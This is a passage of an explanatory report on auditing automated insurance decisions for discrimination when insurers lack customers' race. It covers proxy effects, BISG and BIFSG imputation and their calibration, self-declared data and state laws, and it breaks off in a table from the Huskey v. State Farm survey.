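# Auditing automated insurance decisions for discrimination without imputing protected attributes

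## What an audit asks, and why the data are missing

An audit for discrimination compares how an insurer treats different groups of people: whether it accepts them, what it charges them and how it handles their claims. The groups are defined by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex or disability on which the law restricts differences in treatment. Statistical models now make or recommend many of these decisions, so the auditor usually examines a formula and the thousands of outcomes it has produced. Most insurers cannot calculate even a simple measure, such as the difference between the average premiums of Black and white customers, because they do not know their customers' race.

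Underwriting is the decision whether to accept an applicant, and on what terms. Pricing sets the premium, using the facts on the application and any data the insurer has bought from vendors. Claims handling comes after a loss, when the insurer decides whether to suspect fraud, what evidence to demand and how much to pay. It gets less attention than pricing but raises the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) describes *Huskey v. State Farm*, a class action against the home insurer. The case began with two neighbours, one Black and one white, who had similar roof damage but, according to the plaintiffs, very different experiences of claiming for it. The plaintiffs blame State Farm's algorithmic tools for a statistical disparity, but do not allege that anyone at the company meant to treat Black customers worse.

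### How widely insurers use AI

The best figures come from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate. It has surveyed insurers one line of business at a time. As of April 2026, its overview page, *Artificial Intelligence*, listed the May 2025 health survey as the latest.

| Line | Report issued | Insurers responding | Use, plan to use or explore AI | Ordinary regression models count as AI |
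|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

These percentages are hard to compare. They mix insurers that already use a model with insurers that are only exploring one; in health, 78 of the 93 (84%) already used AI, according to the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. The auto answers date from 2021, and Michael Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the survey work, acknowledged in InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* that the years between surveys skew the comparison. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) also notes that the auto and home surveys excluded generalised linear models, the regression formulas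 actuaries have long used to set rates, while the life and health surveys included them. This distinction hardly matters for an audit, because a regression from the 1990s can produce a difference by race as easily as a neural network can. The auto and home figures therefore understate how many insurers have models to test.

Cole and colleagues report that 80% of auto insurers used, planned to use or were exploring AI in claims, 40% in rating and 31% in underwriting. Among home insurers, the figures were 62% in underwriting and 60% in claims. In life insurance, the risk class that a model assigns largely determines the price. The NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* counted 29 companies with automated approval or denial in live use and 29 with models that set the risk class, often with no human intervention.

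Health insurers are more cautious about using AI to refuse requests than to approve them. The NAIC found that, of the 76 that sell individual policies, 29 had AI in live use to approve prior authorisations (requests for the insurer's consent before treatment) and only four had it in live use to deny them. One insurer explained that its model either approves a request or passes it to a person for normal review. If such a model approves one group's requests more readily, people in the other group wait longer for an answer but have no automated denial to complain about.

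### Two meanings of unfair discrimination

Actuaries use "discrimination" to mean distinguishing between risks, which is part of their job. They have traditionally judged whether it is unfair by looking at cost. *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Leong, Moncher and Jordan, 2024) starts from the Casualty Actuarial Society's ratemaking principles, under which a rate is not unfairly discriminatory if it is "an actuarially sound estimate" of all the costs the insurer can expect from the risk. Under this test, which this report calls the cost standard, the fairness of a price difference between two customers depends only on whether expected cost justifies it, regardless of who the customers are.

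The other meaning, the group standard, concerns a difference tied to a protected attribute, and it varies in strength. Several US states and the European Union forbid insurers to set auto rates by sex, even where men and women differ in their claims. Leong and colleagues concede that this can look unfair to an actuary, since some people then pay more than their expected losses and others less, but they leave the decision to society. Colorado's statute covers external consumer data (such as credit history or purchasing habits) and the models that use them, where these correlate with a protected attribute and lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for a group. But the outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", and losses count as part of that practice, so an insurer can defend a disparity by pointing to differences in cost. The strongest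 version requires similar premiums across groups, whatever the groups cost to insure. *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026) calls this solidarity and acknowledges that one group then subsidises another.

The two standards can lead to different conclusions, as an invented example shows. An auto insurer has 1,000 customers in group A and 1,000 in group B. It does not know which group anyone belongs to, but it knows whether each person drives a lot and whether their credit is good or poor. The premium starts at $300, with $200 more for high mileage and $100 more for poor credit. We ignore expenses and profit and assume that each premium equals the average claims cost of the people who pay it.

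| Customer type | Premium and average cost | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage, good credit | $300 | 480 | 160 |
| Low mileage, poor credit | $400 | 120 | 240 |
| High mileage, good credit | $500 | 320 | 240 |
| High mileage, poor credit | $600 | 80 | 360 |

These prices meet the cost standard by construction, but group A pays $400 on average and group B pays $480. The insurer fails a standard that premiums should not differ by group. It could argue that it complies with Colorado's wording.

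### Raw gap, adjusted gap, allowed factors

The $80 is the raw gap, which is the difference in an average outcome between two groups with nothing held constant. An auditor may think it misleading, since group B drives more and people who drive more have more accidents. The auditor therefore compares customers with similar mileage. Among low-mileage customers, group A averages $320 and group B $360. Among high-mileage customers, the figures are $520 and $560. The difference in both cases is $40. This is the adjusted gap, the difference left after the auditor holds chosen factors constant. Mileage is here an allowed factor, meaning one that the auditor accepts as a legitimate explanation.

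If the auditor also allows credit as an explanation, the adjusted gap drops to zero, because two customers with the same mileage and credit pay the same premium. A pricing formula gives equal prices to equal inputs, so an auditor who allows every input will never find a gap in the formula's prices, however the insurer built it. The same price list therefore supports a gap of $80, $40 or zero, depending on which explanations the auditor judges legitimate, and more data will not settle that judgement.

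People disagree about particular factors. Côté and colleagues list credit score in Ontario as a sensitive variable, along with race in Texas and sex in Europe. Even traffic violations, which record how someone drives, may be biased if police enforce the rules unevenly, as Leong and colleagues note. In that case, an auditor who holds violations constant would adjust away some of the discrimination the audit is meant to detect.

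The District of Columbia's insurance department compared auto premiums by race. Black drivers, and to a lesser degree Hispanic drivers, paid more than white drivers and Asian and Pacific Islander drivers, but the differences in losses were even larger. Leong and colleagues report that the department concluded a premium difference by race was not enough to establish bias. In this report's terms, the department found a raw gap and judged it by the cost standard.

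### Why deleting race does not delete the difference

The insurer in the example never used anyone's group, but the gap appeared anyway, partly because the insurer charges for mileage and credit, and the table shows that the groups differ in both. A second mechanism is harder to see and takes a little arithmetic to explain.

Suppose that among the 1,000 low-mileage customers, credit has nothing to do with accidents. Group A customers cost $240 a year and group B customers cost $480, whatever their credit, because group B lives where traffic is heavier. The insurer does not record traffic. The good-credit customers are 480 people who cost $240 and 160 who cost $480, for an average of $300. The poor-credit customers are 120 people who cost $240 and 240 who cost $480, for an average of $400. These averages equal the premiums in the table. If the insurer fits a model without group membership,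 the model will add a $100 surcharge for poor credit, entirely because credit is a proxy variable for group membership.

Côté and colleagues measure this by comparing two premiums. The "unaware" premium is the best prediction of losses from everything except the sensitive variable, and the "aware" premium is the best prediction that controls for that variable. One way to calculate the aware premium is to estimate costs with the group in the model, so that credit no longer acts as a proxy for it, and then charge everyone the average over the two groups. In the example, every low-mileage customer would pay $336 (60% of $240 plus 40% of $480). The unaware premium is $36 lower than that for 640 people with good credit and $64, or 19%, higher for 360 people with poor credit.

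A similar lopsided pattern appears in real data on about 768,000 vehicles that an insurer covered in Québec in 2016 and 2017, with 16 rating variables and an average claims cost of around $190 a year. The sensitive variable was credit score, split into high and low. Omitting it without any other adjustment gave most policyholders a modest rebate but overpriced a vulnerable minority by 15% to 30%. This is good evidence that proxy effects can be large in an ordinary auto portfolio, but these data cannot show how large they are for race.

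An insurer also cannot easily find the proxies and delete them one at a time. Location may be a clue to ethnicity and occupation to sex, and Côté and colleagues warn that the more variables an insurer holds, the more likely some combination of them will reveal the protected attribute.

A proxy effect is also different from overcharging a group as a whole. In the traffic version of the example, low-mileage customers in group B pay $360 on average, which is less than the $480 they cost. Under the cost standard, the overcharged customer is the one in group A with poor credit, who costs $240 and pays $400. A proxy effect is therefore possible even where premiums differ between groups by less than losses do, as in the District of Columbia.

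The example has two versions, one where credit predicts accidents and one where it only stands in for the group. Both give the same premiums and the same $40 difference, at least for low-mileage customers, whose premiums are calculated above. The insurer's files also look the same in both. To tell the versions apart, someone has to compare claims costs with group membership, which requires knowing each customer's group.

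### Why insurers seldom hold the attribute

The Québec study was possible because the researchers had a credit score for every policyholder. They assume throughout that the insurer collects the sensitive variable, and they admit that this may raise privacy concerns. But insurers usually don't collect race. An insurer that may not price on race has no commercial reason to ask about it, and if it did ask, a rejected applicant could later point out that the company knew their race. US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants for their race and report the answers to the government, but auto, home and life insurers have no general federal duty to do so.

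Health insurers are a partial exception. Humphreys reports that some of them gather race from administrative and clinical records and use statistical inference only to fill gaps. The same survey also covered testing, which the earlier ones mostly did not. Of the 84 companies that answered, 63 test the outcomes of their algorithms for bias, but only 32 use statistical methods to infer protected characteristics. So at least 31 insurers test for bias without inferring anyone's group. Some presumably hold self-declared data. Others may use "bias" to mean something that has little to do with differences between racial groups, and the published counts do not separate the two.

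People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some would infer the missing attribute from data the insurer already has, usually with BISG, a method that turns a surname and an address into a probability for each racial or ethnic group. Others would ask customers to state their group and compare outcomes among those who answer. An auditor can also look for differences without labelling any customer, for instance by comparing a model's prices across neighbourhoods with different populations. Still others would control which variables go into a model and require the insurer to show that its prices follow cost, without testing outcomes by group.

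## The case for inferring race from names and addresses

An insurer that has never asked its customers about race still has their names and addresses. In the United States, both help predict race because racial groups differ in their surnames and in where they live. Imputation means estimating a protected attribute from such data, and its supporters think the estimates are good enough for an audit.

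Convenience is an important part of the case for inferring race. The insurer does not have to change its application form or wait for replies, and an auditor can examine policies sold years ago. Inference also covers people who would never answer a question about race. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* used the records of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which covers about 3 million people a year. Only 19% of the members had told the insurer their race, and the researchers imputed it for the other 81%. Without imputation, they would have had to assume that the 19% resembled the rest.

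Supporters add that applying one formula to the same public tables tests every insurer in the same way, while self-declared data would vary with how each company asked and who chose to reply. Because an audit concerns averages, auditors can estimate whether Black policyholders pay more without establishing whether any particular policyholder is Black. A method that is often wrong about individuals may still be close to right about a portfolio of 100,000 people, and most of the argument over imputation is about whether it is.

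### How BISG works

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses two US Census Bureau tables. One gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each racial or ethnic group. The other counts the residents of each small area by group, usually down to the block group, which is smaller than a census tract. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, set out the full calculation in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). It used a list of 151,671 surnames, each held by at least 100 people, which together cover about 90% of the population.

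Write r for a group, s for a surname and g for an area. The auditor wants P(r | s, g), the probability that someone with this surname in this area belongs to group r. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(r | s, g) = P(r, s, g) ÷ P(s, g).

The top of this fraction splits into three factors, P(s) × P(r | s) × P(g | r, s). They are the frequency of the surname, the share of its bearers who belong to the group, and the share of those people who live in the area. The bottom is the same product added up over all the groups. P(s) appears in every term, so it cancels:

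P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′, s)],

where the sum runs over every group r′. This is Bayes' rule, and so far it is exact. The trouble is that no public table gives P(g | r, s), which would mean knowing how, say, Black people named Jones spread themselves across neighbourhoods. BISG substitutes P(g | r), the distribution of Black people in general:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)].

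The substitution is valid only if, among people of the same race, a surname gives no further information about where they live. This independence assumption is false in some obvious ways. Relatives share surnames and often live near one another. "Asian" is also a broad category, and an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

Suppose an invented customer has a surname shared by people of whom 60% are white, 35% are Black and 5% belong to other groups. A Black person is four times as likely to live at her address as a person from any other group. Only the ratios matter, because any factor common to all groups cancels.

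| Group | Surname probability | Relative likelihood of the address | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Black | 0.35 | 4 | 1.40 | 0.68 |
| Other | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 2.05, and dividing each by that total gives the last column, which adds up to slightly less than 1 only because of rounding. Her surname alone suggested that she was probably white, but adding her address changes the estimate to probably Black.

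The 4 is the share of all Black adults in the country who live in her block group, divided by the share of all white adults who do. It is not the ratio of her Black neighbours to her white ones, and her neighbourhood could be half white. With the 2010 census counts that the CFPB used, a block group that housed 20 of every million Black adults and 5 of every million other adults would have roughly 550 Black residents, 790 white residents and 250 others.

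### Adding the first name

BIFSG adds the first name by multiplying each product by P(f | r), the share of group r who have first name f. It also assumes that among people of the same race, first name is unrelated to surname and address. If the customer's first name is twice as common among white people as in the other groups, the products become 1.20, 1.40 and 0.05, and her probability of being Black drops from 68% to 53%.

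The Census Bureau publishes no matching table of first names. The original version of BIFSG uses a list of 4,250 first names that Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, drew from mortgage applications. Mortgage applicants are more likely to be white than the country's population as a whole.

Inference also does not cover every customer. In the CFPB's test on mortgage applications, 12% of the records dropped out, nearly all because the surname was not on the list. An auditor can keep these people by using the address alone, but the estimates get worse, more so for some groups than for others. The list has the surnames of 97% of Black Americans and 86% of Asian Americans, according to Appel, Borden and colleagues in *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing*, the report of a conference that the audit consultancy ORCAA and the law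 firm DLA Piper held in September 2023.

Census counts cause a different problem. Imai, Olivella and Rosenman, in *Addressing census data problems in race imputation*, point out that the census often records zero members of a minority in places where some live. Because BISG multiplies a probability based on surname by one based on location, someone named Hernandez on a block with no recorded Hispanic residents gets a zero probability of being Hispanic. Their version of BISG treats the census counts as measurements with error and adds more names from voter files.

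### Hard labels and weights

An auditor can use BISG's probabilities in two ways. One is hard labeling, which assigns a person to a single group. The auditor might choose the most probable group, or label only people whose probability passes a threshold such as 80%. The other is probability weighting, which counts each person partly in every group. The customer above would count as 0.68 of a Black customer and 0.29 of a white one. To get the average premium for Black customers, the auditor multiplies each premium by that customer's probability of being Black, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the probabilities.

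Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers with exactly her probabilities, and the probabilities are right. Assigning each customer to the most probable group would label all 1,000 as Black, although about 290 are white. Weighting by the probabilities gives the correct mix of 683 Black, 293 white and 24 other customers, without determining any individual's race.

The CFPB compared the two approaches on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their race. Its text gives the comparison for Hispanic applicants, and its appendix tables contain the data for the same calculation for the other large groups.

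| Group | Reported | Sum of probabilities | Labelled at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 157,856 | 151,832 (4% too low) | 143,432 (9% too low) |
| Hispanic | 11,073 | 11,516 (4% too high) | 8,314 (25% too low) |
| Black | 11,871 | 14,262 (20% too high) | 5,210 (56% too low) |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 8,646 | 9,567 (11% too high) | 7,411 (14% too low) |

Weighting performs best in every row, but it does much less well for Black applicants than for the Hispanic applicants the CFPB chose for its illustration. The threshold misses more than half of the Black applicants.

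Surnames and addresses predict race and ethnicity better for some groups than for others. For Hispanic applicants, surname alone correlates at 0.78 with reported ethnicity, and adding the address raises this only to 0.81. For Black applicants, the correlation is 0.40 for surname, 0.58 for address and 0.70 for both together. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, partly because many enslaved people took or were given the names of the white people who enslaved them. As a result, many Black applicants get middling probabilities, and a threshold excludes them. For American Indians and multiracial people, the correlations are 0.06 and 0.05. Five applicants in the sample had a probability above 90% of being American Indian, but none had reported that they were. An auditor should not use BISG for these groups. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates*, which applied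 the method to injured workers in Washington State, omits results for them.

A method can count the members of each group correctly and still get the gap between the groups wrong. Among the 1,000 customers above, weighting cannot separate Black customers' premiums from white customers' premiums, so it gives both groups the same average. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Practical Application of Bias Measurement and Mitigation Techniques in Insurance Pricing* (2025) simulated two groups whose outcomes differed by 21 percentage points. Assigning each person to their most probable group gave a gap of 9 points, and weighting by probability gave 7. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) finds that with real names and premiums, the estimated gap can be too large or too small.

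The Casualty Actuarial Society also describes a third option, in which the auditor randomly assigns each person a race according to the estimated probabilities, computes the gap, and repeats this many times. In the simulation, this was no more accurate on average than weighting, but it produced a range of results. That range reflects only the randomness of the assignments, so an auditor who treated it as the full uncertainty would be overconfident. Over 100 draws, one group's rate ranged from 49% to 56%, while the true rate was 60%.

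### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy, the share of people who get the right label, can be a poor measure of how well BISG works. The Casualty Actuarial Society tested several versions on 5.7 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. Labels based on address alone (by ZIP code) were correct for 78% of them, compared with 81% for BISG and 84% for BIFSG. But 76% of these voters are white, so labelling everyone white would have been correct for 76%. The improvement is easier to see among Black voters, of whom 33% were correctly labelled using address alone, 57% using BISG and 62% using BIFSG. Even with BIFSG, 38% of the people labelled Black had described themselves as something else.

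Worse, two versions of BIFSG with the same accuracy can give very different estimates of a population's racial mix. The calculation can start with the surname, the address or the first name, and the order matters because the tables describe different populations. The first-name table describes mortgage applicants, so when the actuaries started with the first name, they in effect took the racial mix of mortgage applicants as their starting point. Accuracy stayed at 84%, but the share of voters labeled "Black" fell from the correct 17% to 8%.

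Calibration is the better test when the probabilities are used as weights. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of being Black are Black. The customer in the example may well be white, but that would not make the 68% estimate any less sound.

The CFPB's tables show how BISG does on this test. Among the 3,693 mortgage applicants whose probability of being Black was 90% or more, the average probability was 96%, fairly close to the 92% who had reported being Black. In the 40% to 50% band, the average was 45%, but only 33% had reported being Black. The CFPB attributes the difference to the census tables, which describe the whole population, in which 12% of adults were Black, while about 6% of mortgage applicants were.

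An insurer's customers also differ from the national population. Home insurers mostly cover homeowners, and a company that sells through employers covers people with jobs. An auditor should therefore expect raw BISG probabilities to be inaccurate for most portfolios, and the standard fix is to recalibrate them. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, did this for people who bought health plans on HealthCare.gov. *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation* describes how RAND researchers filled in missing data with a modified BIFSG, then adjusted the probabilities to the distribution of race among enrollees who had reported it. Greengard and Gelman, in *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), adjusted the estimates to known group totals and checked the result against voter lists.

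Both repairs need either some self-declared race data or the racial make-up of the insurer's customers, and insurers usually have neither. This weakens the claim that inference needs no new data, though perhaps only slightly. Speakers on voting rights at the Boston conference thought that even a small comparison of inferred with self-declared race, in the same place and setting, would make the method far more persuasive.

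Good calibration does not guarantee an accurate estimate of a disparity. Cory McCartan, a statistician who spoke at the conference, argued that predicting individuals' race well is neither necessary nor sufficient for measuring a disparity well. A prediction method that mislabels more people can give a better estimate of the disparity, depending on whether its errors are related to the outcome.

### From health plans to car loans to insurance

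The method comes from health research. Health plans wanted to find out whether their minority members got worse care, but most had no data on race. *A New Method for Estimating Race/Ethnicity and Associated Disparities* (Elliott, Fremont and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study, used the records of nearly 2 million members of a national health plan who had reported their race. Combining surname and address by Bayes' rule was 74% more efficient than address alone at estimating individuals' race, and 56% more efficient at estimating the size of each group. The paper presents the method as a stopgap "until self-reported race/ethnicity data are available". A year later, *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (Elliott, Morrison and colleagues, 2009) added the longer surname list to produce BISG in its present form. Medicare, the federal health programme for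 older people, has its own version, which Haas, Elliott and colleagues (2019) refined with answers from 284,627 people in a Medicare survey.

A health plan that misjudges a disparity may spend money on the wrong programme, but in lending, regulators have used estimates of race as evidence that a company broke the law. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race but generally also forbids them to ask about it, except for mortgages, so regulators needed another way to get the information. In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Department of Justice ordered Ally, a large auto lender, to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty. Ally set a base interest rate and let car dealers add a markup. The agencies found that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. The contracts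 did not record race, so the agencies used proxies to estimate the probability that each borrower belonged to a given group, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2014).

The CFPB published its method and computer code only the following summer. That November, Inside Mortgage Finance's *AFSA Study Disputes Bureau’s Indirect Auto Finance Methodology* (2014) reported on a study for an auto lenders' trade association that found significant bias and high error rates in BISG. One of the study's main findings concerned an 80% threshold, which the CFPB had said it did not use, so that criticism applied to a weaker approach than the CFPB's own. Zhang (2018), an economist at a federal bank regulator, later compared several proxies on mortgage data in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies* and found that BISG predicted reported race best. This result supports choosing BISG over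 the other proxies, but it doesn't show that BISG is accurate enough to justify a fine.

Ally settled, so no trial tested the estimates, but the case shows that two agencies were willing to rely on inferred race. It also shows a weakness in the argument from averages, because compensation goes to individuals. Once the agencies had found a disparity, they had to identify the borrowers who would receive the money, which meant deciding whether a 68% probability was enough to qualify someone.

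Insurance regulators took up the method about a decade later. Colorado used BIFSG to examine life insurance and the District of Columbia used it for auto insurance. Appel and colleagues describe these projects as a significant step forward and disclose that ORCAA, the firm that co-hosted the conference, had worked on both. Their report is the fullest account of how the method reached insurance, but it comes from people who sell this kind of analysis. They do acknowledge open questions, including when BISG would overstate a disparity and how closely a rule should specify the method.

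A popular software package for BIFSG, surgeo, treats every first name as equally common. On the North Carolina voters, this raised accuracy from 83.9% to 84.5% but cut the share labeled "Black" from 17% to 13%. Two insurers could therefore both truthfully report using BIFSG and get different results from identical customers. To apply one test to all insurers and get comparable results, a regulator would have to prescribe the tables, the software and the choice between labels and weights.

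### Who holds the inferred race

Appel and colleagues know of no law that stops US insurers from asking about race or inferring it, but many insurers would rather keep the "plausible deniability" of not knowing. The proposal to infer race therefore raises the practical question of who infers it and who keeps the result.

The simplest option is to have the insurer infer race from names and addresses, as Colorado's draft rule for life insurers would have required. The insurer then has estimates of every customer's race, which it wanted to avoid, and must make sure that the people who set prices never see those estimates.

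In the Colorado and District of Columbia projects, insurers gave the regulator their policy data, and the regulator used BIFSG to infer race and then compared the groups. The companies never held the inferred race labels, and the regulator treated every company the same way. But the regulator ended up with names, addresses, policy details and inferred race together. It also needed legal power to demand the data. The District drafted its request with the industry's comments and then used its examination authority to make every auto insurer answer.

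ORCAA offers a third arrangement, a platform with what it calls a double firewall. The insurer uploads its data and receives an analysis by inferred race, but never sees any individual's label. The part of the system that performs the analysis never receives names or addresses, so an intermediate step has to convert them into race probabilities and pass on only those probabilities and the outcomes. The home-rental company Airbnb set up a similar system to measure perceived race, because hosts who turn guests away react to what they see. An outside firm recorded the race it perceived from users' profile photographs, and Airbnb's system released the labels only in aggregate.

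A double firewall keeps inferred race labels out of the insurer's files, but the insurer could still produce its own, because it already has the names, and the census tables and the CFPB's code are free. The firewall's value is mostly legal and organisational, because the company can show that its pricing staff had no access to anyone's inferred race. The drawback is that the insurer cannot check the labels behind a result it disputes and has to trust whoever runs the platform.

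### Buying the data from a broker

An insurer could also buy race or ethnicity data from a commercial data broker, a company that compiles personal information, largely from public sources, and sells it for marketing and other uses. Appel and colleagues compared broker data with BISG on several samples. Inference covered more people: BISG and BIFSG failed to assign a race or ethnicity to 5% to 10% of people, while the brokers had none for 15% to 25%.

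It is harder to say which source is more accurate, because these comparisons had no self-declared race. BISG and the broker data agreed to within a percentage point on the shares of Hispanic and of Asian and Pacific Islander people, but the broker data made the samples three to five points more white and correspondingly less Black. Broker errors could explain the difference, since brokers' records tend to be worse for minorities; one broker, Experian, had the right age for 82% of white people and 73% of Hispanic people. But BISG errors could also explain it. The CFPB's mortgage test, which did have reported race, found that BISG estimated too few white applicants and too many Black ones. The broker's totals might therefore be better for customers who resemble mortgage applicants. An auditor can find out only by asking some of the customers their race.

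## The case for asking people to declare their group

The tests of BISG on mortgage applicants and on voters both relied on people who had stated their race. If self-description is the benchmark, the obvious alternative to predicting people's race is to ask them.

Asking people also works for attributes that names and addresses barely reveal. No census table gives the share of people with a given surname who are disabled, Buddhist or gay. Asking also lets an auditor count people in the racial groups for which BISG fails. Baeder, Baird and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Imputing Race and Ethnicity*, a report for the Society of Actuaries, used a health insurer's records in which 14,587 people had described themselves as multiracial and 4,674 as American Indian or Alaska Native.

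The other argument is about consent. A person who answers a voluntary question knows that the insurer has the information and can find out what it is for, while someone whose race an auditor infers usually knows neither. An auditor who imputes a race to a customer who ticked "prefer not to answer" overrides that refusal, and Baeder and colleagues ask whether the company will do it anyway.

Self-description is an imperfect benchmark, because people's answers depend on the options offered and can change over the years. The US government's 1997 standard requires only five categories for race and two for ethnicity, and Haley, Dubay and colleagues, in *Collection of Race and Ethnicity Data for Use by Health Plans*, report that people who cannot find themselves on the list may lose interest in answering. Where an insurer's staff react to a customer's appearance or voice, the race they perceive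 may matter more than the one the customer would declare.

### What US law permits

Published accounts of the law seem to conflict. Appel and colleagues knew of no law that stops US insurers from asking about race. Baeder and colleagues, citing the American Academy of Actuaries, write that some states would have to change their laws first. Lawyers working with Haley and colleagues found no state or federal law that bars employers or group health plans from collecting the data for a permitted purpose, such as reducing health disparities.

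Looking at what each rule covers resolves most of the conflict. *States that restrict payers from collecting race and ethnicity data from members* (Becker's Payer Issues, about 2022) quotes rules from five states.

| State | What an insurance application may not do | Exception in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | Identify the applicant's race, colour, religion, ancestry, national origin or sexual orientation | None quoted |
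| Maryland | Ask about race, creed, colour or national origin | Data used only to evaluate quality of care and performance |
| New Hampshire | Ask about race or ethnicity | None quoted |
| New Jersey | Ask about race, creed, colour, national origin or ancestry | Hospital and medical insurance forms that collect demographic data |
| New York | Ask about race | None quoted |

So Appel and colleagues' statement is too broad, at least for application forms. But according to AHIP, the health insurers' trade association, the five rules cover only applications, and an insurer may ask people once they are members. The rules also do not apply to employer health plans governed by federal law, which is why the lawyers who looked at group plans found no obstacle.

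An auto, home or life insurer has less room than a health insurer, because the exceptions in Maryland and New Jersey are for health data. The protections against misuse can be narrower too. Maryland Statutes' *Collection of Racial and Ethnic Data; Nondiscrimination* (2020) forbids health insurers to use race data to reject people, cancel their policies or raise their rates, but the section does not apply to life, annuity, long-term care or disability insurance. (Other Maryland laws may still forbid such uses.)

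These rules can change quickly. Pennsylvania had banned the question since 1969, but the Pennsylvania Insurance Department (2022) announced that it would stop enforcing the ban as long as insurers used the answers only for "diversity, equity and inclusion purposes". The state's regulation now permits the question under conditions described below.

An auditor may also be able to use answers that people have already given to another organization. Baeder and colleagues note that the Federal Trade Commission got data on race from the Social Security Administration for a 2007 study of credit-based scores in auto insurance. Few others could do this, because agencies restrict the use of such records and the Census Bureau keeps individual answers closed for 72 years. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Sourcing Protected Class Information in P&C Insurance* suggests a permanent arrangement for property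 and casualty insurers, in which an outside body would hold protected attributes much as a credit bureau holds credit histories.

### How many people answer

Public programmes commonly ask people to declare their group. Every state's Medicaid agency, which runs health coverage for people on low incomes, asks applicants for their race, ethnicity and language, according to the State Health Access Data Assistance Center's *Collection of Race, Ethnicity, Language (REL) Data in Medicaid Applications* (2021). Federal law makes the answer optional, and Haley and colleagues report low data completeness in many states.

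Insurers usually publish completeness, which is the share of people whose race is on file, not the response rate. An insurer that asked half its members and got answers from 60% of those asked would have race data for 30%, and an outsider could easily conclude that the other 70% had refused. The 19% at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts is ambiguous in the same way.

With that caution, commercial health insurers' data on race is often incomplete. In 2019, fewer than a quarter of commercial plans had race data for even half their members, Becker's Payer Issues reports. One large insurer told Haley and colleagues that it had complete data for a quarter of its commercial members, mostly from medical records, laboratories, enrolment forms and immunisation registries. The file that Baeder and colleagues used was more complete, with a self-reported group for 55% of about 1.4 million people.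 The remainder combined "unknown" with "other", so some of those people had probably answered. Children were the most likely to be in that combined category, at 57%, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over.

Low completeness partly reflects how much effort has gone into collecting the data, and much higher rates are possible. Baeder and colleagues describe a set of more than 10 million Connecticut hospital records in which only 2% lacked race and 1% lacked ethnicity. Hospital staff can ask patients in person, though Haley and colleagues warn that providers sometimes record what they see instead of asking. Pressure on insurers also helps. California required insurers to collect these data even before the Affordable Care Act, but according to the Commonwealth Fund's *State-Based Marketplaces Can Improve Race and Ethnicity Data Collection*, self-reporting lagged until the state's insurance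 marketplace set a specific goal and gave insurers three years to meet it.

People may refuse to declare their group because they suspect that the answer will affect their coverage, or feel that the question invades their privacy. Haley and colleagues add that people from historically marginalised groups may fear discrimination, or fear that someone will use the data to blame them for their own poor health. These explanations are plausible but mostly second-hand. They come from more than 50 interviews with experts and a meeting of representatives from 27 organisations. Elevance Health, a health insurer, paid for the work. A survey of people who had refused would be better evidence.

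Answers from only some people are still useful because they can improve the inferences about everyone else. Baeder and colleagues describe a study of Connecticut birth records that trained a regression model on 5% of the available records, using each mother's stated race along with her surname, census tract, age and insurance type. The model correctly identified 60% to 63% of Black mothers, while the forerunner of BISG identified 39%. Some of the improvement may have come from the local data or the extra variables rather than the regression method, but an insurer can get any of it only by first asking some people to state their race.

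### The survey behind *Huskey v. State Farm*

People outside an insurer can also ask people to declare their group. Jacqueline Huskey, a Black homeowner in Matteson, Illinois, sued State Farm in December 2022 over its handling of a claim for hail damage. Riian Wynn, whose white neighbour had similar storm damage, joined the case the following March. Two people's experiences could not show a pattern, and neither woman had access to State Farm's files, so their lawyers relied on a survey.

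New York University's Center on Race, Inequality, and the Law worked on the survey with Fairmark Partners, a law firm that helped bring the suit, according to Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Against State Farm Alleges Racial Discrimination in Claims Handling* (2022). The polling company YouGov conducted it online in 2021, questioning 648 white and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in Illinois, Indiana, Michigan, Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) gives three results. The last column below adds a rough 95% range for each difference, which assumes the respondents were a simple random sample.

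| Experience of claiming | White | Black | Difference in points | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid within a month | 39% | 30% | 9 | 1 to 17 |
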